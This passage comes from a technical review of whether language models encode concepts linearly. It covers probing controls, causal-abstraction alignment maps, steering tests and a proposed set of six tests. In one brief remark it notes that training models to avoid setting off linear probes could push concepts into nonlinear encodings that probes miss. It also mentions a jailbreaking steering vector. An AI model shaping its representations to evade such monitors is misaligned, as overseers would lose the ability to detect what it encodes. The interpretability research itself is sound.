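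*Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) finds the same limitation in later work by Park and colleagues on hierarchies of concepts. That work covers only unembedding vectors, and only concepts that fit into one token, so it can't show whether a model represents Babe Ruth as a kind of baseball player.

Jiang and colleagues' theory predicts directions only for concepts that distinguish possible next tokens, so the mismatch doesn't refute it. If the next word of a film review is probably "the", encoding whether the review is favourable in the final activation does little to improve the prediction. But the theory doesn't explain why a sentiment probe works at layer 15.

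### Models that make the same predictions

Two models with different activations can produce identical probabilities. Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024) worked out in *All or None* which linear properties such models must share. If two such models have activations of the same dimension, and both the activations and the differences between unembedding vectors span the whole space, an invertible linear map takes one model's final activations to the other's. This map keeps parallel lines parallel, so if one model has a common gender direction, the other does too.

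Without these conditions, the theorem guarantees less. Suppose that all the differences between unembedding vectors lie in a plane in three-dimensional space. Each activation could then move any distance at right angles to the plane without changing the model's probabilities. The theorem therefore preserves parallel directions only within the part of the space that affects the predictions. Yet researchers often see parallel directions when they plot the activations' main directions of variation, even though large movements outside that part would obscure them. Marconato and colleagues suggest that real models may happen to meet the stricter conditions, or that the training algorithm or architecture favours simpler arrangements.

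Their result could explain why linearity is common across models, but not why it arises. The result also requires the two models' probabilities to be exactly equal, which is unlikely for real models.

Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, derive a formula for the final activation itself. They assume that the next token y depends on the prompt x only through a set of discrete concepts. For any combination c of their values, Bayes' rule then gives

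log P(y|x) = log P(y|c) + log P(c|x) − log P(c|x, y)

They average this over combinations, weighting each by P(c|y), and subtract the same expression for a reference token. The left side becomes the dot product of λ with a difference of unembedding vectors. With as many independent differences as λ has dimensions, one can solve for λ:

λ(x) ≈ A·[log P(c₁|x), log P(c₂|x), …] + b

The approximation works only if the last term of Bayes' rule contributes little. The paper's conditions for this include that the prompt and next token together almost determine the concepts, and that the tokens in the calculation differ little in what they reveal about the concepts. "King" and "queen" can't both be among these tokens, because they reveal different genders.

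On its own, the formula could place almost no constraint on the activations, because A has a column for every combination of concept values, and thirty yes-or-no concepts have over a billion combinations. If the lists of log-probabilities for a million prompts are linearly independent, some matrix A will reproduce any set of activations for those prompts. Liu and colleagues get a stronger prediction by considering two prompts that almost completely determine the concepts and differ in only one of them. If that concept has two values, the difference between the activations lies along the same direction for every such pair that differs in that concept.

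Their test on real models is weak evidence for this. For 27 concepts, they compared difference vectors with the weights of linear classifiers and found that each classifier's weights lined up mainly with the difference vector for its own concept. But they trained each classifier on the same activations they used to compute that vector. Also, in thousands of dimensions even unrelated vectors are nearly perpendicular, as Lee and colleagues note about similar evidence.

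### The argument from use

Elhage and colleagues give an argument that also applies to the middle layers. A typical neuron computes σ(w·h + b), which applies a nonlinearity to a linear function of the activation h. If a feature has its own direction, a neuron in the next layer can therefore respond to it in a single step. In the film-review example, a neuron can read the verdict directly once the model has written it to h₃, but if the verdict exists only as the product h₁h₂, the model has to compute it first. Training should therefore favour encodings that later layers can read without extra computation.

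This might also explain why linearity is clearest in the middle layers, where many later layers still have to use the activation. It also predicts that features that later layers use should be easier to read with a linear probe than features they don't use, a difference that smoothness does not imply.

However, gradient descent does not necessarily find an encoding just because it is convenient, and Lee and colleagues say the idea that networks tend to retrieve information in ways that take little computation is largely speculative. The amount of computation needed to use a nonlinear encoding also depends on the architecture. Llama 3's MLPs, for example, can compute h₁h₂ within one layer.

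### Linear representation and linear accessibility

The argument from use assumes that if a model represents features as directions, later layers can read them linearly. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) shows that this doesn't follow. The paper calls a set of features linearly represented if the activation h fits Elhage and colleagues' additive formula, with a strength zᵢ and a representation vector aᵢ for each feature i. The features are linearly accessible if each also has a probe vector bᵢ such that bᵢ·h is within a small error ε of zᵢ.

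Suppose there are m features, of which at most k are active at once, with strengths between −1 and 1. The reading for feature i is

bᵢ·h = zᵢ(bᵢ·aᵢ) + the sum of zⱼ(bᵢ·aⱼ) over the other active features

The second part is interference, which stays below ε for every combination of features if each overlap bᵢ·aⱼ is below ε/k. Random directions in d dimensions have overlaps of about 1/√d, so getting overlaps that small takes on the order of k² neurons, times log m to cover all the pairs.

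| Method of reading the features | Number of neurons, for a fixed ε and leaving out constants |
|---|---|
| Any method | k log(m/k) is enough |
| Linear probes | k² log m is enough, and at least (k²/log k)·log(m/k) is necessary |

With a million features and 100 active at once, these formulas give about 900 neurons for any method. For linear probes, they give 20,000 neurons as necessary and 140,000 as sufficient. The formulas omit constants, so these numbers show only how the requirements scale. They also apply to the worst case, in which all the interference has the same sign. Interference would usually partly cancel, so fewer neurons could be enough if occasional errors are acceptable.

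A layer could therefore fit the additive formula exactly and still hold features that no linear probe can read reliably. Smoothness doesn't determine whether linear probes can read the features, because the activation is a linear function of the feature strengths either way. For features that are either on or off, the quadratic scaling remains even if the probes include an offset and an activation function such as ReLU.

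A feature's probe vector and representation vector can also point in different directions. If the representation vectors for "cat" and "happy" are (1, 0) and (1, 1), the probe vectors (1, −1) and (0, 1) read both features without error, although the "cat" probe is at 45 degrees to the "cat" representation vector. Garg and colleagues prove that the two can be almost perpendicular if the vectors can be long. Evidence from probes supports accessibility, while steering along a feature's direction depends on its representation vector.

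Their bounds show that the number of linearly accessible features can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, as long as few features are active at once. Linear accessibility therefore isn't too restrictive to be realistic, but the bounds don't show that training produces it.

### How a common direction develops

Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, follow a concept's direction throughout training. They use two concepts, shape and colour. Let s be 1 for squares and −1 for circles, and let c be 1 for red and −1 for blue. Apart from a constant, the average activation for each kind of object is

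sS + cC + scI

where the vectors S, C and I are at right angles. The interaction I is the part that depends on the combination, like the verdict in the film-review example. Going from circle to square adds 2(S + I) for red objects and 2(S − I) for blue ones. If ν is ‖I‖²/‖S‖², the cosine similarity between these two shape directions is (1 − ν)/(1 + ν). There is a common direction only if I is zero.

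For a two-layer network without activation functions, trained on squared error, Yang and colleagues solved the equations exactly. They assumed symmetrical data and an output layer that is always at its optimum. The cosine similarity ends at

(1 − √(νₓνᵧ)) / (1 + √(νₓνᵧ))

where νₓ and νᵧ are the values of ν for the inputs and for the targets. Suppose νₓ = 1, so the shape directions are at right angles in the inputs, and νᵧ = ¼, so their cosine similarity in the targets is 0.6. It then ends at 1/3 in the network. This network is exactly linear, with no Taylor remainder at all, and it still doesn't have a common shape direction. If the targets have no interaction, the result is 1, so the common direction comes from the data rather than from the smoothness of the network.

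In the same example, nine hidden layers would raise the final value to 0.55, closer to the targets' 0.6. The theory also predicts that the cosine similarity changes steadily from the first layer to the last, so it can't explain a peak in the middle layers. However, probe accuracy and steering depend on more than cosine similarity.

Longer training can make a concept's direction less consistent. Yang and colleagues allow targets with an interaction, which can keep the final cosine similarity below 1. If the interaction is weak enough and the initial weights are very small, the similarity comes close to 1 and stays there for a long time before falling to its final value. In Jiang and colleagues' simplified problem, it ends at exactly 1 because all the word pairs have the same two prompts to separate.

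Activation functions tend to reduce alignment. For very wide networks with one of two types of activation function, Yang and colleagues prove that applying the function never brings the two shape directions closer together if their cosine similarity is positive. With ReLU, the directions can end up opposite if the interaction dominates the inputs. To test this in Gemma 4, they replaced the activation function in one MLP with the identity, which leaves its input unchanged. The directions for all 18 language pairs, such as English and Spanish, became more consistent. Linear probes generalised at least as well for 17 of the 18 pairs, but the average gain was only about one percentage point.

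### What linear tools can find

The many linear features reported in the literature may make networks look more linear than they are. A linear probe can find only linear structure, a difference of means always produces a vector, and a sparse autoencoder represents every activation as a sum of directions. Researchers can therefore miss a nonlinear encoding unless they use other tools. Lee and colleagues make a related criticism of studies that assume the hypothesis without trying nonlinear methods, which might have given better results.

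This selection effect can't explain an individual success, because a probe could have failed on new prompts, and steering vectors often do fail. Linear tools can also find other structures, as when Engels and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to find the circle of weekdays. The effect matters most for the strong version of the hypothesis, because a list of successes from linear tools doesn't show what proportion of all features are linear.

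It also weakens the broader view that trained networks are linear almost throughout. Some of the evidence for that view is that averaging the weights of two fine-tuned models often produces a working model. As with very wide networks, this is evidence of linearity in the weights rather than in the activations.

The selection effect could become stronger if developers trained models to avoid setting off linear probes. Such training could favour nonlinear encodings of the concepts the probes were meant to detect.

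## What tests would separate a linear encoding from a merely smooth one?

A linear tool's success is evidence for a linear encoding only if the tool could have failed. Lee and colleagues argue that the weak version of the hypothesis, that some features are directions, can't be refuted. A defender shown a nonlinear feature can reply, "well, that wasn't one of the *some* features!" Checking more features doesn't settle the matter, because there is no end to them. For instance, turning "king" into "queen" and expecting a nurse to be a woman are both called gender, but a model might encode them differently. Every new model also has a new activation space, in which old results may not hold.

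### A definition that can fail

Lee and colleagues therefore propose a definition for one claim at a time. The researcher names a model, a location in it, a feature, a dataset, a loss function ℓ and a tolerance ε. The model represents the feature linearly if some matrix W and offset b satisfy

average of ℓ(Wh + b, y) ≤ ε

Here h and y are the activation and the feature's true value for an input, and the average runs over the dataset. Smoothness doesn't guarantee that suitable W and b exist. In the film-review example, where the verdict is h₁h₂, the best affine classifier misclassifies one review in four, so the claim is false for any tolerated error rate below 25%.

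The result depends heavily on the loss and the tolerance. If 95% of the inputs lack a feature, a probe that ignores the activation and always predicts "no" meets a tolerance of 5%. The weekday circle, which Lee and colleagues count as a counterexample to the strong hypothesis, satisfies their own definition if the loss is the share of wrong days, but not if the loss is the squared error in predicting the day's number and the tolerance is small.

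The second half of the definition, about use, requires an intervention to produce the matching change in the output, but it doesn't limit how far the intervention may move the activation. Lee and colleagues include an intervention that copies part of another prompt's activation, in a subspace whose dimension the researcher chooses. If the subspace is the whole space, this replaces the entire activation, and at the last layer the output always becomes the other prompt's, however the model encodes the feature. If any rise in the log-odds counts as the matching change, a tiny step along the gradient also meets the requirement.

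The definition also doesn't require comparing the linear readout with a nonlinear one. A probe with a 4% error rate meets a 5% tolerance even if a curved boundary would make no errors.

### Fitting any labels

A linear probe can have a low error rate on the data used to fit it simply because it has enough adjustable numbers to match any labels. An affine function of a 4,096-dimensional activation has 4,097 of them, the weights and the offset. Fitting it to 4,097 activations means solving 4,097 linear equations, which have a solution for any labels if no activation lies in the flat space through the others. A theorem Thomas Cover published in 1965 implies that even with 8,194 activations in general position, an affine classifier can fit half of all possible two-class labelings.

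The same counting argument applies to comparisons between models. Yao and colleagues cite earlier work showing that an invertible linear map can turn almost any set of activations into any other if the activations have at least as many dimensions as there are sampled inputs. In that case, finding such a map between two models is not evidence that they encode the inputs similarly.

Testing a probe on held-out data, the usual check, does not always rule out memorisation. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to recognise parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. They also trained probes on a control task in which every word in the vocabulary had a fixed, random tag, so "dog" might always be tagged as a preposition. A probe can learn this task only by memorising each word's tag. Most words in the test sentences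 also occur in the training sentences, so memorising still works on held-out text.

| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Difference (selectivity) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP with one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The linear probe's 71.2% on random tags is high for a choice among 45 tags. The control also changed the comparison between ELMo's layers. The first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second was more selective (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer's small advantage in accuracy may come from making word identity easier to read.

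*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions selectivity's assumption that success on random tags comes entirely from the probe. An activation that identifies the word contains everything needed to look up its tag, so the success comes partly from the activation. As an alternative to control tasks, *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how many bits it takes to transmit the labels to someone who has the activations. A probe that needs many examples before it predicts well uses more bits. Testing on words that never occur in the training data also avoids the problem.

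### Fitting any algorithm

Allowing nonlinear maps creates the opposite problem. In research on causal abstraction, a network counts as implementing an algorithm if the two respond alike to interventions. Suppose the algorithm computes a variable, such as whether the subject is plural, and uses it to choose a verb. The researcher looks for an alignment map φ, an invertible function that rewrites the activation so that certain coordinates hold this variable. They run the network on one prompt, apply φ, replace those coordinates with their values from a second prompt, undo φ and let the network finish. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network gives the same answer as the algorithm does under the same swap. If φ is a rotation, a high score is evidence that the variable occupies a linear subspace.

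Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if φ can be any invertible function, some φ gives a perfect score for any algorithm and any network that meets five conditions. A perfect score is then not evidence that the network uses the algorithm. The inputs must be countable, as strings of text are. At each layer, every input must have its own activation, and every output must be reachable from some activation. The network must also solve the task and have enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables. φ can identify which inputs were involved in a swap because every input has its own activation. Since every output is reachable, inverting φ can then lead to an activation that gives whatever answer the algorithm requires.

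Their experiments suggest that this is a practical problem too. They tested Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on prompts such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". With an eight-layer neural network as φ, the score was almost perfect throughout the largest model's training, even at its random initial weights. The model only began to learn the task at around step 3,000. These maps were ordinary neural networks, so requiring φ to be smooth would hardly have excluded them.

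Linear maps did much better as a test. Their score followed the model's performance and came close to perfect only at the end of training. Sutter and colleagues say this inclines them towards the linear representation hypothesis, but that they can't turn the intuition into an argument. The linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy, so they may have learned part of the task. The learned alignment map failed when the test prompts used names that weren't in the training prompts. The general theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that a map learned from some inputs will work on others.

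Even a linear map can pass a test for the wrong reason. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical model in which one neuron records whether the subject of a sentence is a man or a woman, but no later layer uses that neuron. A separate direction controls whether the verb is "is" or "are". Suppose the activation is (−1, −0.5) for "The man next to the counter" and (1, −0.5) for "The woman next to the counter", where the first coordinate is the unused neuron and the second is the verb direction. The model outputs "are" only if the second coordinate is positive, so it correctly outputs "is" for both.

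If the map's new coordinate is instead the reading along w = (1, 1)/√2, halfway between the two directions, the woman's reading is √2 higher than the man's. Swapping her reading into the man's activation adds √2·w = (1, 1), which gives (0, 0.5), and the model outputs "are". The swap moves gender information from a direction that doesn't affect the output to one that does, so it looks as if the subject's gender controls the number of the verb.

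*Parasite Features* reports that a standard search for linear maps finds such features in experiments on syntactic agreement and two-digit addition. It concludes that high intervention accuracy is necessary but not sufficient. A simple check reveals the problem in the example above. Changing the man's activation by its full difference from the woman's, (2, 0), leaves the output at "is".

### Changes of coordinates

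Whether a set of activations is straight depends on the coordinates. If we describe the weekday circle by angle and distance from the centre, the days lie on a straight line. This change of coordinates is smooth and invertible between any two neighbouring days. Such changes always keep an encoding smooth, but in general only affine changes keep it linear. To claim that an encoding is linear, we therefore need a reason to prefer the activations' ordinary coordinates, up to affine changes. Transformers provide one, because their layers add vectors to the residual stream and read it through matrices.

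Many common measures need more than this. Yao and colleagues sort them by the changes of coordinates under which they stay the same:

| Change of coordinates | What stays the same |
|---|---|
| Any invertible affine map | Equality of two differences; dimension of a subspace; whether a plane separates two classes |
| Rotation, reflection, shift or uniform rescaling | Also cosine similarities and the subspace of the leading principal components |
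| Rotation, reflection or shift | Also lengths, distances and the size of a steering vector |

High cosine similarity between difference vectors depends on both the activations and the chosen metric, the rule for measuring lengths and angles. For example, (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles, but multiplying the first coordinate by 10 gives (10, 1) and (10, −1), which have a cosine similarity of 0.98. By contrast, if "queen" minus "king" exactly equals "woman" minus "man", the two differences stay equal after any affine change of coordinates.

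In practice, difference vectors are never exactly equal, and calling them nearly equal requires a metric. One option is to measure the error in the model's output. If swapping one difference vector for another changes the log-odds by 0.1, the change is 0.1 in every coordinate system.

The choice matters more at some locations than others. Inside an attention head, queries and keys affect the output only through their dot products. In ordinary dot-product attention, multiplying every key by an invertible matrix and every query by its inverse transpose leaves the model's function unchanged, so that function doesn't determine the angles between keys. This change doesn't affect the residual stream, so it is no reason to dismiss angles there. Yao and colleagues accept that the angles inside one trained model are a fact about that model, but they would want to see the same angles after repeated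 training runs before anyone draws a more general conclusion.

### Linear and nonlinear readouts of Gemma

The result of comparing linear and nonlinear readouts depends heavily on which linear readout one picks. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, gave Gemma-2-2B prompts with one-token answers, such as "Paris is the capital of". The linear score is how often the top token is correct when the model's final normalisation and unembedding matrix are applied to the activation at an earlier layer. The nonlinear score is computed the same way after a small trained MLP has corrected the activation. Billa calls these scores across layers, together with a measure of sensitivity to random perturbations, a linear accessibility profile.

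| Type of prompt | Model's own accuracy | Best linear score | Best nonlinear score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequences | 78% | 0.71 | 0.95 |
| Arithmetic | 66% | 0.69 | 0.90 |
| Word changes | 62% | 0.51 | 0.65 |
| Analogies | 72% | 0.45 | 0.63 |
| Geography | 60% | 0.28 | 1.00 |

The linear score was zero for all five types up to layer 15 of 25, while the nonlinear score for sequences was already 0.91 at layer 5. Billa concludes that the model encodes many answers nonlinearly before converting them to a linear form.

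But the unembedding matrix is only one linear readout. Suppose layer 10 stores each answer along its own direction, and later layers rotate these directions to line up with the unembedding vectors. A linear probe at layer 10 could then read every answer, but Billa's linear score would be zero. The MLP could raise the nonlinear score by learning the rotation. Billa acknowledges that the score measures "one specific linear projection, not general linear decodability".

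Another of Billa's experiments suggests that this explains a good part of the gap. A tuned lens applies an affine correction at each layer, trained on ordinary text. At layer 22, this correction alone raised the geography score from 0.26 to 0.70. The lens also made answers readable two to five layers earlier but didn't close the gap. Billa takes the remaining gap as confirmation that the encoding is nonlinear. However, the MLP, unlike the tuned lens, was trained on the kinds of prompts it was tested on. An affine map trained on the same prompts as the MLP would be a fairer comparison.

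The MLP got every geography prompt right, while the model got only 60% right. The activations may contain answers that the model fails to output, or the MLP may have learned facts from its training prompts. Training the same MLP on activations from a Gemma model with random weights would help distinguish between these explanations.

Billa also trained a linear classifier, logistic regression, and tested it by cross-validation, on prompts left out of its training. It was over 93% accurate at every layer, which looks like strong evidence that the answers were linearly readable throughout. Billa dismisses this result because a classifier can separate any two groups in 2,304 dimensions. That explains high accuracy on the training prompts, but not on the prompts left out.

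Group sizes may be a better explanation. For steering, Billa divided the prompts into those with one chosen answer and the rest. Only 10 of the 433 sequence prompts had the answer "November", so if the classifier's task was to tell these groups apart, always guessing "not November" would be 97.7% accurate. The 93% figure is therefore not good evidence for or against a linear encoding.

The linear score is much more useful for predicting steering. In five models, its rank correlation with the largest effect of steering was between 0.86 and 0.91, across up to 24 concepts with two possible answers each. When Billa added a London-to-Paris vector at layer 22 of Gemma-2-2B, the model placed Big Ben in "the heart of Paris, France". At layer 13, where the linear score was zero, the vector had no effect. A high score means the activations already point towards the right output tokens, so it makes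 sense that adding a difference of means there would promote those tokens. A low score is a reason to expect steering to fail at that layer, but it isn't evidence that the encoding is nonlinear.

### A set of six tests

Each of these results leaves some way for a nonlinear encoding or response to pass as linear. We assembled the following set of tests, mostly from existing work. The first three concern the response, and the others apply to the encoding as well.

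| Test | What it can rule out | What can still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the step in advance | Success only at the tiny distances covered by Taylor's theorem | A response that jumps within the step |
| Check that the response is proportional | Plateaus, jumps and levelling off | A response in which a second concept reverses the effect |
| Add two vectors | Interaction between those two vectors | Interaction with a third concept, or curvature along each vector |
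| Move to new contexts | Memorised words and vectors fitted to particular prompts | A correlation that also holds in the new contexts |
| Use untrained models and control directions | Results that don't depend on training or on the chosen direction | A learned effect that is nonlinear |
| Fit a nonlinear rival | A linear fit that misses structure the rival can find | Structure that neither of them can find |

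### Step length and proportionality

The size of the step should match a change that the model makes by itself, such as the difference between its activations for two prompts that differ only in the concept. For example, *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) starts from a shuffled prompt, measures how far its activation is from that of the correct prompt, and checks whether the steering direction still works with a step of that size. If a vector works only at ten times the natural size, it may be producing a change that the model never makes by itself.

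Let v be the chosen step and f the log-odds of one answer over another. The response is proportional if

f(h + sv) − f(h) = s·[f(h + v) − f(h)]

for every s between 0 and 1, within an error chosen in advance, such as 10% of the total change. Checking only the midpoint is not enough. If the log-odds stay near 0, jump at s = ½ and then stay near 10, they may be exactly 5 at the midpoint, as a straight line would be. At s = ¼ they are still near 0, where a straight line would give 2.5.

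A smooth response to steering also doesn't show that an encoding is linear. *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks* (2026) reports that the effect of steering "varies smoothly" with its strength, but the effect would vary smoothly even in a model with a plateau, as long as the plateau had no sharp corner. Researchers need to test each prompt separately, because averaging over prompts whose effects jump at different strengths can produce a straight line.

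Passing this test doesn't show that the model learned anything. Every vector passes at the last layer, and an untrained model may do better than a trained one at earlier layers, because training produces the plateaus.

### Additivity

A response can be proportional along each of two vectors and still be nonlinear when both are present. The interaction between vectors u and v at the activation h is

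f(h + u + v) − f(h + u) − f(h + v) + f(h)

If f is affine, this is zero for every h, u and v. For the film-review function f(h) = h₁h₂, take h = (−1, −1), which is "not bad", with u = (2, 0) and v = (0, 2). Adding u changes "bad" to "good", and adding v removes "not". The four values are f(1, 1) = 1, f(1, −1) = −1, f(−1, 1) = −1 and f(−1, −1) = 1, so the interaction is

1 − (−1) − (−1) + 1 = 4

Along u alone, the response is f(h + su) = 1 − 2s, so it changes in exact proportion to s, and the same holds along v. Adding either vector lowers the response by 2. If the response were linear, adding both would lower it from 1 to −3, but f(h + u + v) is 1.

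This test also needs a step size chosen in advance. If we multiply both vectors by t, each changes the verdict by −2t, while the interaction is 4t². At t = 0.01, the interaction is 2% of either effect. More generally, if L bounds the norm of the Hessian over the parallelogram between the four points, the interaction is at most L‖u‖‖v‖. Any function with continuous second derivatives therefore passes if the vectors are short enough.

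The measured interaction also depends on the output scale. Suppose the log-odds start at 0 and each vector adds 2, so that both together add 4. The interaction is zero in log-odds, but in probabilities it is 0.982 − 0.881 − 0.881 + 0.5 = −0.28, and the softmax causes all of it.

Zero interaction alone does not establish linearity. The function h₁³ + h₂³ has no interaction between its two coordinates, but it is curved along both. If the response is proportional to step size along u and along v, and the interaction is zero for every pair of steps su and tv with s and t between 0 and 1, then f is affine on the whole parallelogram. This is a much stronger result than success with one steering vector, though it covers only two directions at one activation.

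Existing work on combined steering doesn't quite perform this test. *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* (2026) combines vectors for output language, jailbreaking and conciseness in four models. Adding two vectors works when they are roughly at right angles and becomes less reliable as their cosine similarity rises. This could happen even in a perfectly linear model. If the language vector also makes answers shorter, for example, adding a conciseness vector will shorten them too much. The interaction formula subtracts each vector's separate effects, so this overlap would not count against linearity.

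Applying the same formula to the encoding, using the average activations for red squares, red circles, blue squares and blue circles, gives four times I, the interaction vector in Yang and colleagues' analysis of shape and colour. Whether the result is exactly zero doesn't depend on which affine coordinates are used.

### New contexts and controls

The new contexts should differ in whatever the method could have memorised. The alignment maps were tested on new names, and a part-of-speech probe should be tested on new words. A success then rules out simple memorisation, but the method could still rely on a correlation that holds in the new contexts too, such as the one between French text and men. A failure does not by itself show that the encoding is curved, because it can have other causes, such as the answer letters that reversed the effect of some steering vectors.

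An untrained copy of the network is an especially relevant control because it is just as differentiable as the trained one. If a probe or alignment map scores equally well on both, its score is not evidence of anything the model learned. A higher score on the trained network does not establish that the encoding is linear, since training can create nonlinear encodings too.

Control directions serve a similar purpose for steering. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) compares its steering vector with random vectors of the same length, to check whether any equally large disturbance would have the same effect. But "random" and "the same length" both depend on the metric, and a random direction may hardly resemble the differences between real activations. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim used differences between the average activations of randomly paired texts. These are a stricter control, and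 they require no metric if one adds them without rescaling.

Beating a control is still only weak evidence of a linear encoding. Lee and colleagues point out that some statistical tests of the hypothesis can only reject a particular random distribution of activations. Activations can depart from that distribution in many ways unrelated to linearity.

### A nonlinear rival

The last test compares the linear description with a nonlinear one fitted to the same training data and tested on the same held-out inputs. For an encoding, this could mean comparing an affine probe with a small MLP. For a response, it could mean comparing a straight line with a curve on steering strengths left out of the fit. If the nonlinear description is clearly more accurate, the linear one misses something. If they are equally accurate, the linear one is sufficient for that feature and dataset. On parts of speech,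 Hewitt and Liang's MLP beat their linear probe by only 0.1 percentage points, which gives no reason to prefer a nonlinear description.

The rival map also needs controls, because a flexible enough map can fit almost anything. Its advantage over the linear one should persist on new words or names and shrink in an untrained network. Without these controls, a better score may only mean that the rival map has learned the task itself.

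*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) states that nobody had yet found a causal variable that a pretrained large language model realises nonlinearly, although it notes that some linear features need several dimensions. The lack of examples is only weak evidence that such variables don't exist, because most searches have used linear maps, which could not have found them, and the nonlinear maps that Sutter and colleagues tested could find almost any variable, even in a model with random weights.
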